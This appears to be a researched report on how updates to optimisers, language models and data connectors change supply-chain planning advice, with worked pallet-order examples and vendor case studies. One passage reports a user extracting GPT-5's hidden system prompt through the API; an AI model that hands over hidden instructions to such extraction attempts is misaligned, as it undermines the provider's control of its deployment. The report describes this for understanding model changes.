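A question on Gurobi's support forum, *Will Gurobi 8.0.0 and 13.0.1 return different solutions*, shows how much plans can differ within the allowed gap. João, who posted it, wanted to know whether the version alone could change which areas his plan selected for conservation. He was using prioritizr, a free software package that sets up conservation problems and passes them to an optimiser such as Gurobi. He couldn't test this himself because his script did not run with version 8.0.0.

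A member of Gurobi's staff replied that he would not expect the two versions to return the same areas. He added that Gurobi's own default gap is 0.01%, but prioritizr appeared to replace it with 10%. Prioritizr's *Add a Gurobi solver* documentation confirms the 10% default. With the distributor's bound of 100,000, Gurobi would accept plans costing up to about 100,010 under its own default, and up to 111,111 under a 10% gap. Two versions could both report an optimal plan, yet the plans could differ in cost as well as areas.

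João then ran his problem with a gap of zero for the first time, which took about 24 hours. The selected areas still differed from those version 8.0.0 had produced some seven years earlier, but much less than before. He concluded that a mistake in his code was now less likely to explain the difference, though he had not ruled it out.

The case doesn't prove that the new version changed the plan. Nobody reran version 8.0.0 on the same problem, and João didn't say how many areas matched. His new run used the same version with a different gap, so it mainly suggests that the loose gap contributed to the disagreement. This is still useful to planners because the 10% gap was the planning package's default, and someone who knew only Gurobi's default would have expected a gap a thousand times smaller.

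Some planning tools let customers set the allowed gap. In Energy Exemplar's energy-planning software, the default is 0.01%. In a tool that hides this setting, the vendor could raise the gap from 0.5% to 1% to make the software faster, and the distributor's plan at 100,700 would then become acceptable.

### Power schedules that pay generators differently

Electricity markets provide stronger evidence, because researchers have compared near-equal plans with the true optimum. In many markets, an independent system operator decides a day ahead which power stations will run and when. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, reconstructed this problem for 276 generating units over 24 hours, using market data from New England. They ran the optimiser CPLEX until it found the optimum and recorded the other plans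 it found along the way.

In a simplified version of the problem, the optimal schedule cost 8,074,003 dollars. The first schedule that CPLEX found cost only 398 dollars (0.005%) more, yet it raised the price of electricity in one hour from about 60 to 115 dollars per megawatt-hour. Two units that had submitted identical offers both ran at a loss in the optimal schedule, but only one of them did in each of the five earlier schedules.

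Most system operators top up the income of a unit that would otherwise not recover the costs in its offer. These top-ups almost removed the differences in the simplified problem, but not in the complete one, where CPLEX passed through 38 schedules before it reached the optimum. The differences did not shrink steadily as the schedules improved. A schedule within 0.0028% of the optimum changed the units' earnings by an average of 1 cent per megawatt-hour, while a later one, within 0.0010%, changed them by 26 cents. (The paper's table labels these gaps as percentages but prints them as fractions.)

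A planner who sets a smaller optimality gap gets a tighter guarantee on total cost, but the plan may still look very different from the optimal one. An update that switches the distributor from one near-optimal plan to another may make almost no difference to the company, yet be unwelcome to a customer whose delivery day changes.

The study used a version of CPLEX that is now about two decades old, and optimisers have become much faster. But ten years after the study, operators of large markets still often lacked the time to prove a schedule optimal and stopped at an allowed gap, as Eldridge, O’Neill and Hobbs (2018) noted in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*. They found that the financial effect depends heavily on how the market calculates prices. The usual method takes the schedule as fixed and derives prices from it, so a different schedule can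 produce different prices. One alternative they tested calculates prices as if every unit could be partly switched on. This method doesn't use the schedule, and the erratic prices disappeared.

The distributor could apply the same idea by deciding which parts of the plan should not depend on how the optimiser searches for a solution. If it matters that a customer keeps its usual depot, the distributor can make that a constraint or add a penalty for changing it. Otherwise, the optimiser gives no preference to the familiar plan.

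### A different plan or a wrong one

A bug can also make the optimiser return a plan that is worse than the allowed gap permits. In *Potential Numerical Issue in MIP Solving*, a thread on Gurobi's forum, a user posted a problem with four unknowns and three constraints, in which a lower value was better. Gurobi 13.0.0 gave −80,372.0 as the best value, while other optimisers found −80,579.5. A member of staff confirmed that Gurobi 11.0.3 and 12.0.3 had also found the better value and wrote, "It seems it is a bug." The better solution satisfies all three constraints. The two values are 0.26% apart, far more than Gurobi's default gap of 0.01%.

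The distributor can use a similar check after an update. It takes the old plan, checks that it meets this week's constraints, and calculates its cost with this week's data. If the old plan costs 100,300 and the new version reports a plan at 100,700 with a bound of 100,000, the results are compatible. If the new version reports a bound of 100,600, something is wrong, because the bound means that no valid plan can cost less than 100,600, and the old plan does. The fault may lie in the optimiser or in the way the vendor's new code describes the problem.

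The test can miss a bug, because the old plan may also be poor. The update may have corrected an error in the old version, in which case a planner who assumes the old plan is correct could reject the correction. Gurobi lists about 20 fixes for wrong answers in versions 12.0.0 to 12.0.3, many of them for rare cases or special types of problem. According to Gurobi's *Recent Bug Fixes by Version*, version 11.0.2 fixed a fault that occasionally led the optimiser to declare a "massively sub optimal" solution optimal.

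### Records that identify the optimiser as the cause

The plan itself seldom reveals why it changed. The optimiser's log contains much better evidence, but the vendor may have to supply it.

| Record, for the old and the new run | What the planner can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Optimiser name and full version number | Whether the optimiser changed, and which published bug fixes apply |
| Allowed gap, tolerances and time limit | Whether the vendor changed what counts as good enough |
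| Plan cost, bound and final gap | Whether both plans were acceptable, and whether the bounds contradict a known plan |
| Reason for stopping and running time | Whether the optimiser reached the allowed gap or ran out of time |
| Computer type, number of processor threads and random seed | Whether the search could have changed without a new version |
| Fingerprint of the problem | Whether both runs started from the same problem |

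The fingerprint is a short code that Gurobi calculates from the problem it receives. If the fingerprints match, a changed forecast or stock record cannot be the reason for the new plan, so the planner can check the optimiser, its parameters and the computer. If they differ, the planner should look first at the data and at the code that prepares the problem. Fingerprints from different versions may differ even when the problem is the same, because Gurobi's list of fixes for version 12.0 includes corrections to the fingerprint calculation. The vendor should therefore also save the complete problem file, which it can run through both versions with the same parameters on the same computer.

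## How changes to a language model and its instructions alter the advice

An update can also change the language model that, in some planning tools, explains the plan, ranks its problems or drafts the next action.

### Explanations, rankings and drafted actions

Oracle, a large maker of business software, offers several assistants of this kind for supply chain planning. Oracle's *AI Agent* notes describe one that uses a language model to pick out the most important exceptions, which are warnings about problems in a plan, such as supply falling short of demand. Another checks planned orders against exception rules in a document that the customer uploads, or against default thresholds if there is no document. Oracle also lists AI tools that explain planning decisions and compare shipping options.

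These assistants depend on text and default values that the planner may never see. If Oracle changed its default thresholds, the assistant could flag different orders for a customer without its own document. Customers have more control over an assistant for the planning cycle because they copy Oracle's template, refine its prompts (the written instructions a language model receives) if they wish, and publish the copy. They can keep this text and compare it with later versions.

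Suppose the hypothetical distributor's tool recommends eight pallets, as it did after the forecasting model changed. The assistant might explain only that the forecast has fallen by 4% and that eight pallets cover expected demand. It could also say that most of the cut comes from a smaller claimed forecast error. Both explanations are true, but the distributor would probably accept the order after reading the first. The second might lead it to restore the old error in the calculation and order nine pallets.

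### What the language model receives

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The probabilities depend on much more than the planner's question:

advice = L(question, plan, I, C, E, W, H)

Here, I stands for the instructions, C for the context retained from earlier in the conversation, and E for the reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers. W stands for the weights, the model's internal values set in training, and H for the software and hardware that run it. The planner controls the question and, through the data and settings, part of the plan. The planning vendor and the provider, the company that supplies the language model, control the other five.

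The answer can vary even if all of these stay the same, because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.55 and "review" 0.45, the distributor will see both answers over time. If a new instruction reverses these probabilities, "review" becomes the more likely answer, but someone who asks once a week would need months to notice. Developers could reduce the variation with a value called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has removed temperature from the October 2026 version of its API, the connection through which other software uses the models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests that still include it will fail.

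### What a pinned version fixes

A planning vendor can request a language model by a pinned version, which always refers to the same model, or by an alias, a name that the provider can later point to a newer model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of its release and recommended pinned versions for software in live use.

A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its pinned names with the 4.6 generation. Leaving out the version can have the same effect as using an alias. SAP's *Getting Started with Generative AI Hub* describes a configuration that lists permitted models without versions, in which case SAP's general AI platform uses the latest available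 version.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. But it warns that the request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and token-selection software can change, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

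The provider can also add instructions that the vendor did not write. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API. The model gave the correct date, which it must have received in hidden text, even when he added his own instruction to answer in French. Another user extracted what may be the full hidden text, including a target wordiness of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate.

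A hidden date that the provider adds to the prompt can change scheduling advice. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer tested an agent that had to choose the next date for an event, and instructed four models to act as though it were 6 February 2026. Three did so. The fourth, a pinned version of GPT-5 mini, returned 12 February with the explanation that the provider's date took priority. This is one user's simplified test, but it illustrates how the input can change even when a user sends the same question to the same pinned version. If the distributor reran last month's order to check the advice, the model might count the delivery weeks from today.

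Routing software can send a request to a different model even when the user has pinned a specific version. In *OpenAI Model Swithching*, a user called g posted a log from Vapi, a company whose voice assistants run on other companies' models. The user had chosen a version of GPT-4o, but it could not use the tools that the request required, so Vapi's software sent the request to the smaller GPT-4o mini. Vapi confirmed that it switches models when the first lacks a required feature or responds too slowly. A planning assistant with a similar rule could give advice from a different model when heavy use slows its usual one.

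| Part of the language-model stage | Who can change it | Does a pinned version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including the model behind an alias | Provider | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| Planning vendor's instructions | Vendor | No |
| Hidden instructions | Provider | No, and a hidden date changes daily |
| Reasoning effort | Vendor, or provider if the vendor relies on a default | Only if the vendor also specifies the effort |
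| Retained context | Vendor, or the maker of its development kit | No |
| Routing between models or servers | Vendor, provider or a company between them | No |
| Numerical precision and token selection | Provider, or the company that runs the model | No |

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building assistants, but not the API.

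On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, so on 7 April it restored the higher default. If a planning customer leaves a setting at its default, the vendor can change it without altering anything the customer entered.

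The second change, on 26 March, affected Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. Anthropic intended to delete older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

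On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code to keep it brief. The instruction allowed 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. (It does not specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points.)

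Anthropic's checks missed these problems for different reasons. The original tests of the brevity instruction did not include the test that later showed the drop. The context bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. Many staff were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

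The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and restoring the default effort could not fix the forgetfulness. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

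These events concerned programming, so applying them to planning is an inference, but a reasonable one because a planning assistant also needs instructions, a level of effort and a rule for what to retain. A vendor that called Anthropic's API directly would have avoided these three changes but could have made similar ones itself. With a strict word limit, the distributor's assistant might mention the lower forecast and leave out the smaller claimed error. After a long break, it might lose its reasoning for excluding last spring's week of zero sales and count that week as real demand.

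### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's servers that intermittently degraded answers in August and September 2025. None of these faults required a change to the model's weights, and pinning a model and using the API directly would not have protected customers from them.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the share of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

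A small fault rate can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of a fault, a planner who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of at least one fault. Anthropic's errors were not independent because follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users received several degraded answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong.

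The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. To find out whether such a fault affected its advice, a planning customer therefore needs to know both the platform and the model.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some computer code contained obvious errors. A planner would notice Thai text in the explanation of an order but might miss a wrong number.

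The third fault involved numerical precision. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but some operations ran in 32 bits. In that 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.401 for "accept" and 0.400 for "review" both round to about 0.4004 and tie, while in 32 bits they stay distinct. When operations gave different results for which token was most probable, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

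In late August 2025, Anthropic replaced a workaround it had used since December 2024 with what it believed was a proper fix. The change exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

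Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. An answer in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it may still pass a benchmark, but a planner reading it might act on the mistake.

### What providers disclose about changes

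People have disputed unannounced changes since at least 2023. That June, Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick as saying of the API, "The models are static there," but noted that this did not cover ChatGPT itself. Soon afterwards, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* and found that performance fell sharply on some tasks. Critics objected that part of the fall reflected output format. In the programming test, for example, the newer version put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code failed to run as delivered.

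The objection makes the study weaker evidence that the models had lost ability, but a change of format can still disrupt a planning tool that passes the model's answer to another program. If that program expects "8" and receives "8 pallets", it may reject the order or misread it.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) presents a scorecard of what providers disclose. It defines a silent update as a change that affects behaviour but that the provider does not link to a named version and date. The scorecard covers nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts, which are companies that run models from several developers. One rater answered 29 questions about the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a supporting passage for each score.

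| What the provider discloses | Providers |
|---|---|
| Names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the version behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version used in a published safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link the model in service to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, so the zero in the last row does not mean that providers test too little. The API returns a model name supplied by the provider, but outsiders cannot confirm that the weights, instructions and filters behind that name are those of the tested system. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main and does not connect them to the dated version that developers can pin. A planning vendor that cites such a report cannot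 prove that the report applies to the model behind its assistant.

Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stood for ten documented releases over 19 months. Among the hosts, only Together AI published the number format in which it runs each model, and this format can affect the answers. More disclosure is technically possible. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployed model by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that the model is identical to the one tested earlier.

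A co-author checked the scorecard's scores against the evidence but did not independently rescore the providers, and some inconsistencies remain. The paper's text counts four providers that document changes in behaviour, but the accompanying score counts three. One passage also lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias, although Anthropic documents it as pinned. The scores of zero are somewhat more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. But they measured public disclosure, not how often models changed or whether anyone's advice became worse. Researchers have developed ways to detect changes from a model's outputs alone, although six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

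### When a pinned model retires

Customers can use a pinned model version only until the provider retires it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish retirement dates for their models and recommend replacements, some of them several generations newer.

| Pinned version | End date | Full months after the date in its name | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
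| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | GPT-6 Luna |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | 14 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. But GPT-4.1 has only three months on OpenAI's schedule, from 14 October to 14 January, so a vendor should rely on the published date rather than the general rule. Both companies email customers who use the affected model through their APIs. For a planning assistant, that customer is usually the vendor, so the planner learns of the change only if the vendor passes the notice on.

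A vendor may also have to move its instructions because the service that stores them is closing. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own software. A vendor that edits its instructions during the move could change the advice without changing the model.

Software companies that build on other companies' models handle the retirement of those models differently, as examples from general data and automation products show. When OpenAI retired two chat models in August 2026, Make warned customers in its *OpenAI* notice that their automated workflows would stop unless they chose a replacement. Databricks, which sells data-analysis software, may instead temporarily redirect requests to a similar version if a provider gives less notice than Databricks promises its own customers. The service then keeps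 running, but a different model produces the answers.

Some companies publish enough for a customer to follow the changes. UiPath, an automation company, keeps a page listing model retirements across its products. Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025) describes a retirement notice that comes with every answer from a deprecated model on its cloud AI service. The notice goes to the developer's software, so a planner may not see it.

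According to Stanford University's *AI Playground & AI API Gateway Release Notes*, its chat service began to access OpenAI's models directly instead of through Microsoft's Azure cloud on 1 August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a change of supplier can affect answers even when the model's name stays the same.

An intermediary's dates can also differ from the provider's. According to the log, Stanford removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chat service on 24 September, six days before Anthropic announced the model's retirement and more than two months before the retirement took effect. If the distributor's vendor had waited for Anthropic's announcement, it would have had 61 days to choose a replacement, adapt its instructions and test the advice. A distributor that reviews its planning tool once a quarter could have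 received advice from the new model before its next review.

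## How altered data and connections change the plan

An update can change a recommendation by changing the data that reach the forecasting model, the optimiser or the language model, even if all three stay the same. It may alter a connector (the program behind a data feed), the schema (the list of fields in the feed's records and what each one means, such as "quantity, in cases"), or one of the tool's cleaning rules.

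### The 13-pallet order

Suppose the hypothetical distributor still uses its original model, with a forecast of 1,000 cases a week and a target stock of 2,349. It has 1,100 cases in the warehouse and 300 on the way from the supplier. The supplier labels those 300 cases "dispatched", but after an update the connector passes on only shipments labelled "in transit".

| Step | Old connector | New connector |
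|---|---|---|
| Cases in the warehouse | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Cases in transit that the tool counts | 300 | 0 |
| Recorded stock | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Target stock | 2,349 | 2,349 |
| Need | 949 | 1,249 |
| Order in full pallets | 10 | 13 |
| Cases really available for the two weeks | 2,400 | 2,700 |

Every figure on the screen is credible because the warehouse does hold 1,100 cases, the forecast hasn't changed, and on some days a supplier has nothing in transit. The distributor is very unlikely to run out, but it pays for and stores 300 cases it doesn't need.

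The order looks unusual for only one week. If the connector keeps leaving out 300 cases and customers buy the expected 1,000, the distributor will have 1,700 cases next week, but the tool will count only 1,400 and recommend ten pallets again. The extra 300 cases will stay in stock for as long as the fault lasts. Once the vendor repairs the connector, the tool will count all 1,700 and recommend seven pallets. A planner who hasn't heard about the repair might think the seven-pallet order is wrong.

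Running this week's data through last week's software, which separates the effect of an update from the effect of new data, can give the wrong answer here. Write X for the records in the source systems and C for the connector, so that the data reaching the tool are

D = C(X)

The new connector has already removed the 300 cases from this week's D, so the old model and ordering rule would also recommend 13 pallets. In the comparison, the whole increase would appear to come from new data. To find the fault, the distributor has to compare D with X or run the old connector on the same source records. A new cleaning rule is easier to detect with the comparison, provided the cleaning code runs inside the tool, because last week's software then includes the old rule.

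### Absurd orders and believable ones

A data fault's visibility depends largely on how much of the data it affects. The table shows what the distributor's tool would recommend instead of ten pallets. The calculations keep the claimed forecast error at 150 cases.

| Fault | A version that a planner would probably notice | A version that looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Units | All stock arrives in pallets, so 1,400 becomes 14: 24 pallets | Only goods in transit arrive in pallets, so 300 becomes 3: 13 pallets |
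| Cut-off time | Last week's sales cover only one day: 2 pallets | Last week's sales lack one day of seven: 9 pallets |
| Missing value read as zero | Last week's sales become zero: 1 pallet | The model averages ten weeks, and one becomes zero: 8 pallets |
| Renamed code | The tool finds no stock under the new code: 24 pallets | The tool misses only the goods in transit: 13 pallets |
| Duplicated records | Every sale counts twice: 30 pallets | Goods in transit count twice: 7 pallets |
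| Stale data | The tool uses 2,500 cases from months ago: no order | The tool uses last week's 1,300 cases: 11 pallets |

Time zones can cause errors even when each feed is correct on its own. Suppose one feed reports warehouse stock as of 6 a.m. and another reports goods in transit as of noon. If a lorry unloads 300 cases at 9 a.m., neither feed includes them, and the tool recommends 13 pallets. If the stock figure is from noon and the transit figure from 6 a.m., the cases are counted twice and the tool recommends seven. A connector that switches from local to universal time could create either mismatch.

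A missing value read as zero, like the distributor's out-of-stock week last spring, is hard to recognise, but some forecasts are obviously wrong. An SAP support note describes forecasts in the millions or even billions for products whose past sales were in the hundreds or thousands. Its keywords include "missing", "NULL" (an empty value) and "outlier", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that gaps or extreme values in the history can contribute to such forecasts.

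When a product gets a new code, its sales history may stay under the old one. In the model's data, the product then appears to have sold nothing for years before suddenly selling 900 cases a week. SAP's Business ByDesign software has an option to ignore the zeros at the start of a recently added product's history. This would keep the zeros from dragging the forecast down, but the model would still have no data on last year's seasonal peaks.

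Duplicates can be more harmful than omissions because they may make the order too small. With seven pallets, the distributor has 2,100 cases to last two weeks and expects to sell 2,000, so it will run out about one time in three. In an older SAP planning product, some customers saw extra rows or wrong totals after an upgrade. SAP lists "duplicates" among the keywords for that problem.

A feed that stops completely may produce an error message, as in a case SAP reports in which tighter security rules disrupted data transfers to and from its Integrated Business Planning (IBP) software. Old data left in the tool can be harder to spot. Another SAP support note describes an IBP inventory calculation that gave a product a non-zero demand figure, with no error message, even though the product had neither a demand forecast nor sales as input. Results left over from an earlier run are a likely explanation,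 since the note's keywords include "old" and "outputs".

### Outlier correction and real peaks

An outlier is a value outside the range the software expects. SAP gives two possible causes, a data entry error and a one-time event that affected sales. A planner would always want to remove an error, but might keep a value caused by a real event because something similar may happen again.

One common check, which SAP's *Cleaning Data Automatically* calls the variance test, flags values more than a set number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose a hotel buys 900 extra cases from a distributor once a year, bringing that week's sales to 1,900. Sales in the other 51 weeks average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 150. With a limit of three standard deviations, calculated across all 52 weeks, any value above about 1,600 is an outlier, so the cleaning code replaces the 1,900 with 1,000.

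The damage appears a year later, when the hotel is about to order again. The distributor's model averages last week's 900 cases with the figure for the same week last year. Using the corrected history, it forecasts 950 cases, and the tool recommends nine pallets. With the real peak, the forecast would be 1,400 cases and the recommendation 18 pallets. Nine pallets is an ordinary order, but it leaves the distributor with 2,300 cases for two weeks in which it will probably sell about 2,900.

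Sales figures alone don't show whether the hotel will return, but a planner who knows the customer can tell. It therefore helps if the tool marks the values it has corrected.

### Separating a data fault from a real change

A 13-pallet order can also be correct. If demand really rose to 1,150 cases a week, the tool would calculate the same need of 1,249 cases even with all 1,400 cases counted. If the supplier cancelled the 300 cases in transit, the recorded stock of 1,100 would be accurate and the distributor would need all 13 pallets.

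In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) discuss dataset shift, in which a machine-learning system performs worse because the data it receives no longer match the data used to develop it. They warn that even a routine update to health-record software may change a variable's definition, which can lead a model to make incorrect predictions. Similarly, a model trained on one edition of the international disease codes may be inaccurate in a hospital that has adopted the next, because the definitions differ. The letter lists these examples in a checklist and doesn't measure how often such updates cause errors.

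The letter's most detailed case involved a real change in patients. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the vendor Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital switched the model off because it was raising false alarms. The pandemic had changed the patient population, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Repairing a data connection would not have helped, because the fevers were real.

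Dataset shift includes both feed faults and real changes, but they need different remedies. If the feed is faulty, the vendor should repair it and not retrain the model, since retraining on faulty records could build the fault into the forecast. After a real change, the feed is fine, but the model may need retraining.

The distributor can often tell a connector fault from a real drop in supply with simple arithmetic. It started last week with 1,300 cases on hand and in transit, ordered 1,000 more and sold 900, so it should now have 1,400. The tool counts 1,100. The connector is at fault if the supplier confirms that the other 300 are on a lorry, but the tool's count is correct if the supplier has cancelled them.

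When a change affects many products, the pattern among them can help identify the cause, as it can with a new model. A connector fault usually affects records that share a technical feature, such as a status label or warehouse code, while a change in demand is more likely to follow a customer, region or season. The pattern is only a clue, though, because a feed fault can also hide a model fault.

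### How SAP changed its outlier correction

SAP introduced automatic outlier correction in IBP release 2405 on 3 May 2024. According to SAP (2024), the software chooses a method that suits each product's sales pattern and checks a value with several machine-learning algorithms before treating it as an outlier. Implement Consulting Group's *New features of SAP IBP 2405* (2024) explains that the software smooths a value if a majority of the methods classify it as an outlier. The consultancy expected this to catch outliers that older methods missed, but warned that such a "black box" could also clean data wrongly. Customers can set up a marking that controls how the system treats particular values.

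As far as SAP's description shows, the release did not change existing customers' forecasts by default. Customers have to add the algorithm to a forecasting model themselves, and it currently requires SAP's paid AI Units. The decision to correct outliers is less visible in SAP's Auto Machine Learning Forecast, which SAP presented as handling everything automatically, so customers who choose that feature also accept its outlier correction.

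Judging by SAP's training material, release 2602 changed results by default for some customers. From that release on, outlier correction by smoothing ignores zeros if a product's history contains more than two of them. In SAP's example, the old rule reduced a value of 200 to 0, while the new one reduces it to 121. The change affects both ordinary correction by smoothing and the automatic correction introduced in 2024. SAP mentions no switch for keeping the old rule.

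According to Beckers's *SAP IBP 2602 Release Highlights*, the release was due to reach customers' live systems on the weekend of 14 February 2026. A planner whose products sell only in some weeks could therefore have found different forecasts on Monday, with the same sales records and settings. If the forecast was the average of the last ten weeks' sales, including the outlier in SAP's example, it would have risen by about 12 units a week.

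The new rule is probably an improvement, because the old one could erase a large sale. But, as with an improved forecasting model, a customer who had been compensating by hand for the old rule would now order too much. SAP's material doesn't report how many customers were affected or how the change affected their orders. SAP's *Outlier Correction*, a help page for an older planning product, notes earlier "considerable changes" to that product's outlier algorithms in release SCM 4.1.

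### What happened to SAP's data connections

In release 2605, in May 2026, SAP stopped offering Cloud Integration for Data Services (CI-DS), which moves data between a customer's systems and IBP, to new IBP customers. Beckers explains in *What's New in SAP IBP 2605* that existing projects are not affected, and SAPinsider, a publication for SAP users, says they need no action. SAP also confirms in *Harmonization of Integration Tools and Processes* that it will keep supporting CI-DS for existing customers. The retirement was therefore no reason for these customers' plans to change.

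Existing CI-DS customers face a separate change because SAP is moving the service to new cloud infrastructure and closing the old environment on 31 December 2028. In a post on SAP's community site, MichaelMack, a product expert at the company, promised that users would notice no change in "look, feel, or behavior". SAP expects only minimal configuration changes to the agent, the program on the customer's premises that reads the data. The promise may well hold, and customers can test it by comparing the data that arrive before and after the move.

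Release 2605 made a more direct change for customers who use SAP's newer real-time integration. SAPinsider reports that the software now automatically removes deleted transport routes and validates deleted orders. If a customer's planning data still contained a closed route, the optimiser might have planned shipments along it. After the update, the plan would improve even though the planner had changed nothing.

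Small connector updates may also change which records reach the planning software. In November 2024, SAP updated two ready-made connectors that bring product and business-partner records into IBP. It fixed a bug in the setting for data package size and changed how the software reads filters for products, plants and customers. These filters determine which records a connector passes on, so the same filter text could bring different records into IBP after the update. SAP doesn't report that this happened.

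The consultancy Consilio writes that support for Smart Data Integration, one way of connecting data to IBP, ends for order-based planning on 31 December 2027. Customers who depend on it will need to move to real-time integration. Before then, they can run both connections on the same source records and compare the results.

### Checks on data feeds

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes an early large-scale system for catching data faults automatically. Hundreds of product teams at Google used it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. One difficulty the paper reports is that machine-learning software tends to keep running when its data take an unexpected form. The distributor's tool likewise recommends 13 pallets without showing an error message.

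TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, includes a public tool that compares statistics about the data with a schema. For example, if the schema defines a yes-or-no field stored as 1 or 0, the tool reports an anomaly when the highest value is above 1. This check could catch a field whose meaning has changed, but it would not flag a stock figure of 1,100, because any sensible schema for stock would allow that value.

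A distributor can perform five simpler checks with a spreadsheet, ideally before the tool calculates the order.

| Check | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts | Number of records from each feed and warehouse, against recent weeks | Wrong quantities in the right number of records |
| Totals against the source system | Cases in the tool, against the warehouse's and supplier's own records for the same moment | Errors already in the source |
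| Share of missing values | Empty fields and zeros, counted separately, against recent weeks | Records that never arrive |
| Freshness | Time of the newest record in each feed, against the expected time | Old quantities with a new date |
| Distribution by unit | Typical and extreme quantities for each product, separately for cases, pallets and items | Errors small enough to stay within the usual range |

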